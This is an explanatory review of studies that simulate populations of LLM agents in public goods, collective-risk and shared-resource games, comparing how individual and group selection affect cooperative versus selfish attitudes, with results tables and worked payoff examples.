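*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each choose an AI model and tell it to act either for the group ("Collective") or for itself ("Selfish"). Three models wrote 512 strategies for each attitude and game. Users played 20 rounds per game in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with another user. The more the other user had earned, the more likely the first was to copy their model and attitude. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run.

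| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk, where half the group must contribute to avert a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best.

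Mutation switches users between the two attitudes equally often, so without selection half of them would be Collective on average. Selection changed that balance only a little in the public goods and shared resource games with groups of 4, but it greatly reduced the share of Collective users in every game with groups of 64.

Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason for the better results in small groups, because small random groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective users. But in the public goods game, chance differences between groups are not enough to favor contributing. Contributors in a group of 4 give up 1 point and get back half of it, as in Valencia, and random grouping gives them the same partners as free riders on average. A user who always contributes therefore earns 0.5 points less per round than one who never does. Contributing can raise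 a user's score only if it leads others to contribute more. Many of the Collective strategies respond to others' contributions, and one player's contribution makes up a much larger part of what the others see in a group of 4 than in a group of 64.

The model matters as well as the attitude. In the shared resource game with groups of 4, 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the Selfish attitude. Gemini's strategies kept the resource healthy in small groups whatever the mix of attitudes, so the high welfare in this game doesn't depend on Collective users alone.

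Huynh and colleagues varied the population size and kept the group size at six. Each player starts with 40 units, and the group must contribute a total of 120 over ten rounds. If it falls short, every player loses their remaining units with probability p. Huynh and colleagues measured how much each model earned in mixed groups, then calculated which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, the model with the lowest contributions spread, and groups failed more often. When 30 agents formed random groups of six, a model that contributed its fair share of 20 did best when p was moderate or high.

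For example, suppose p is 0.9 and one player contributes 18 while everyone else contributes 20. The player's group collects 118 and misses the target. That player can expect to keep 2.2 units and each of its partners 2, whereas members of a successful group keep 20.

| Population | Player who contributes 18 | Average player who contributes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 players, one group | 2.2 | 2 |
| 30 players, random groups | 2.2 | 16.9 |

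With only one group, there is no variance between groups, so selection favours whoever contributes less than their partners. With 30 players, most fair contributors are outside the group that fails, while the player who contributes 18 is always in it. Although no group reproduces in this calculation, comparing players across groups is enough for a group's success to affect selection.

### Selecting language models by group score

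*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Luis Celiktemel, Edward Eichhorn, Hughes and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of individual and group selection among language models. According to a one-sentence summary by Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. Ladley and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in the prisoner's dilemma with 11-bit strategies. Huynh and colleagues don't report an effect size or whether winning groups stayed together, so it is unclear from their summary whether group scoring or persistent groups protected the prosocial prompts.
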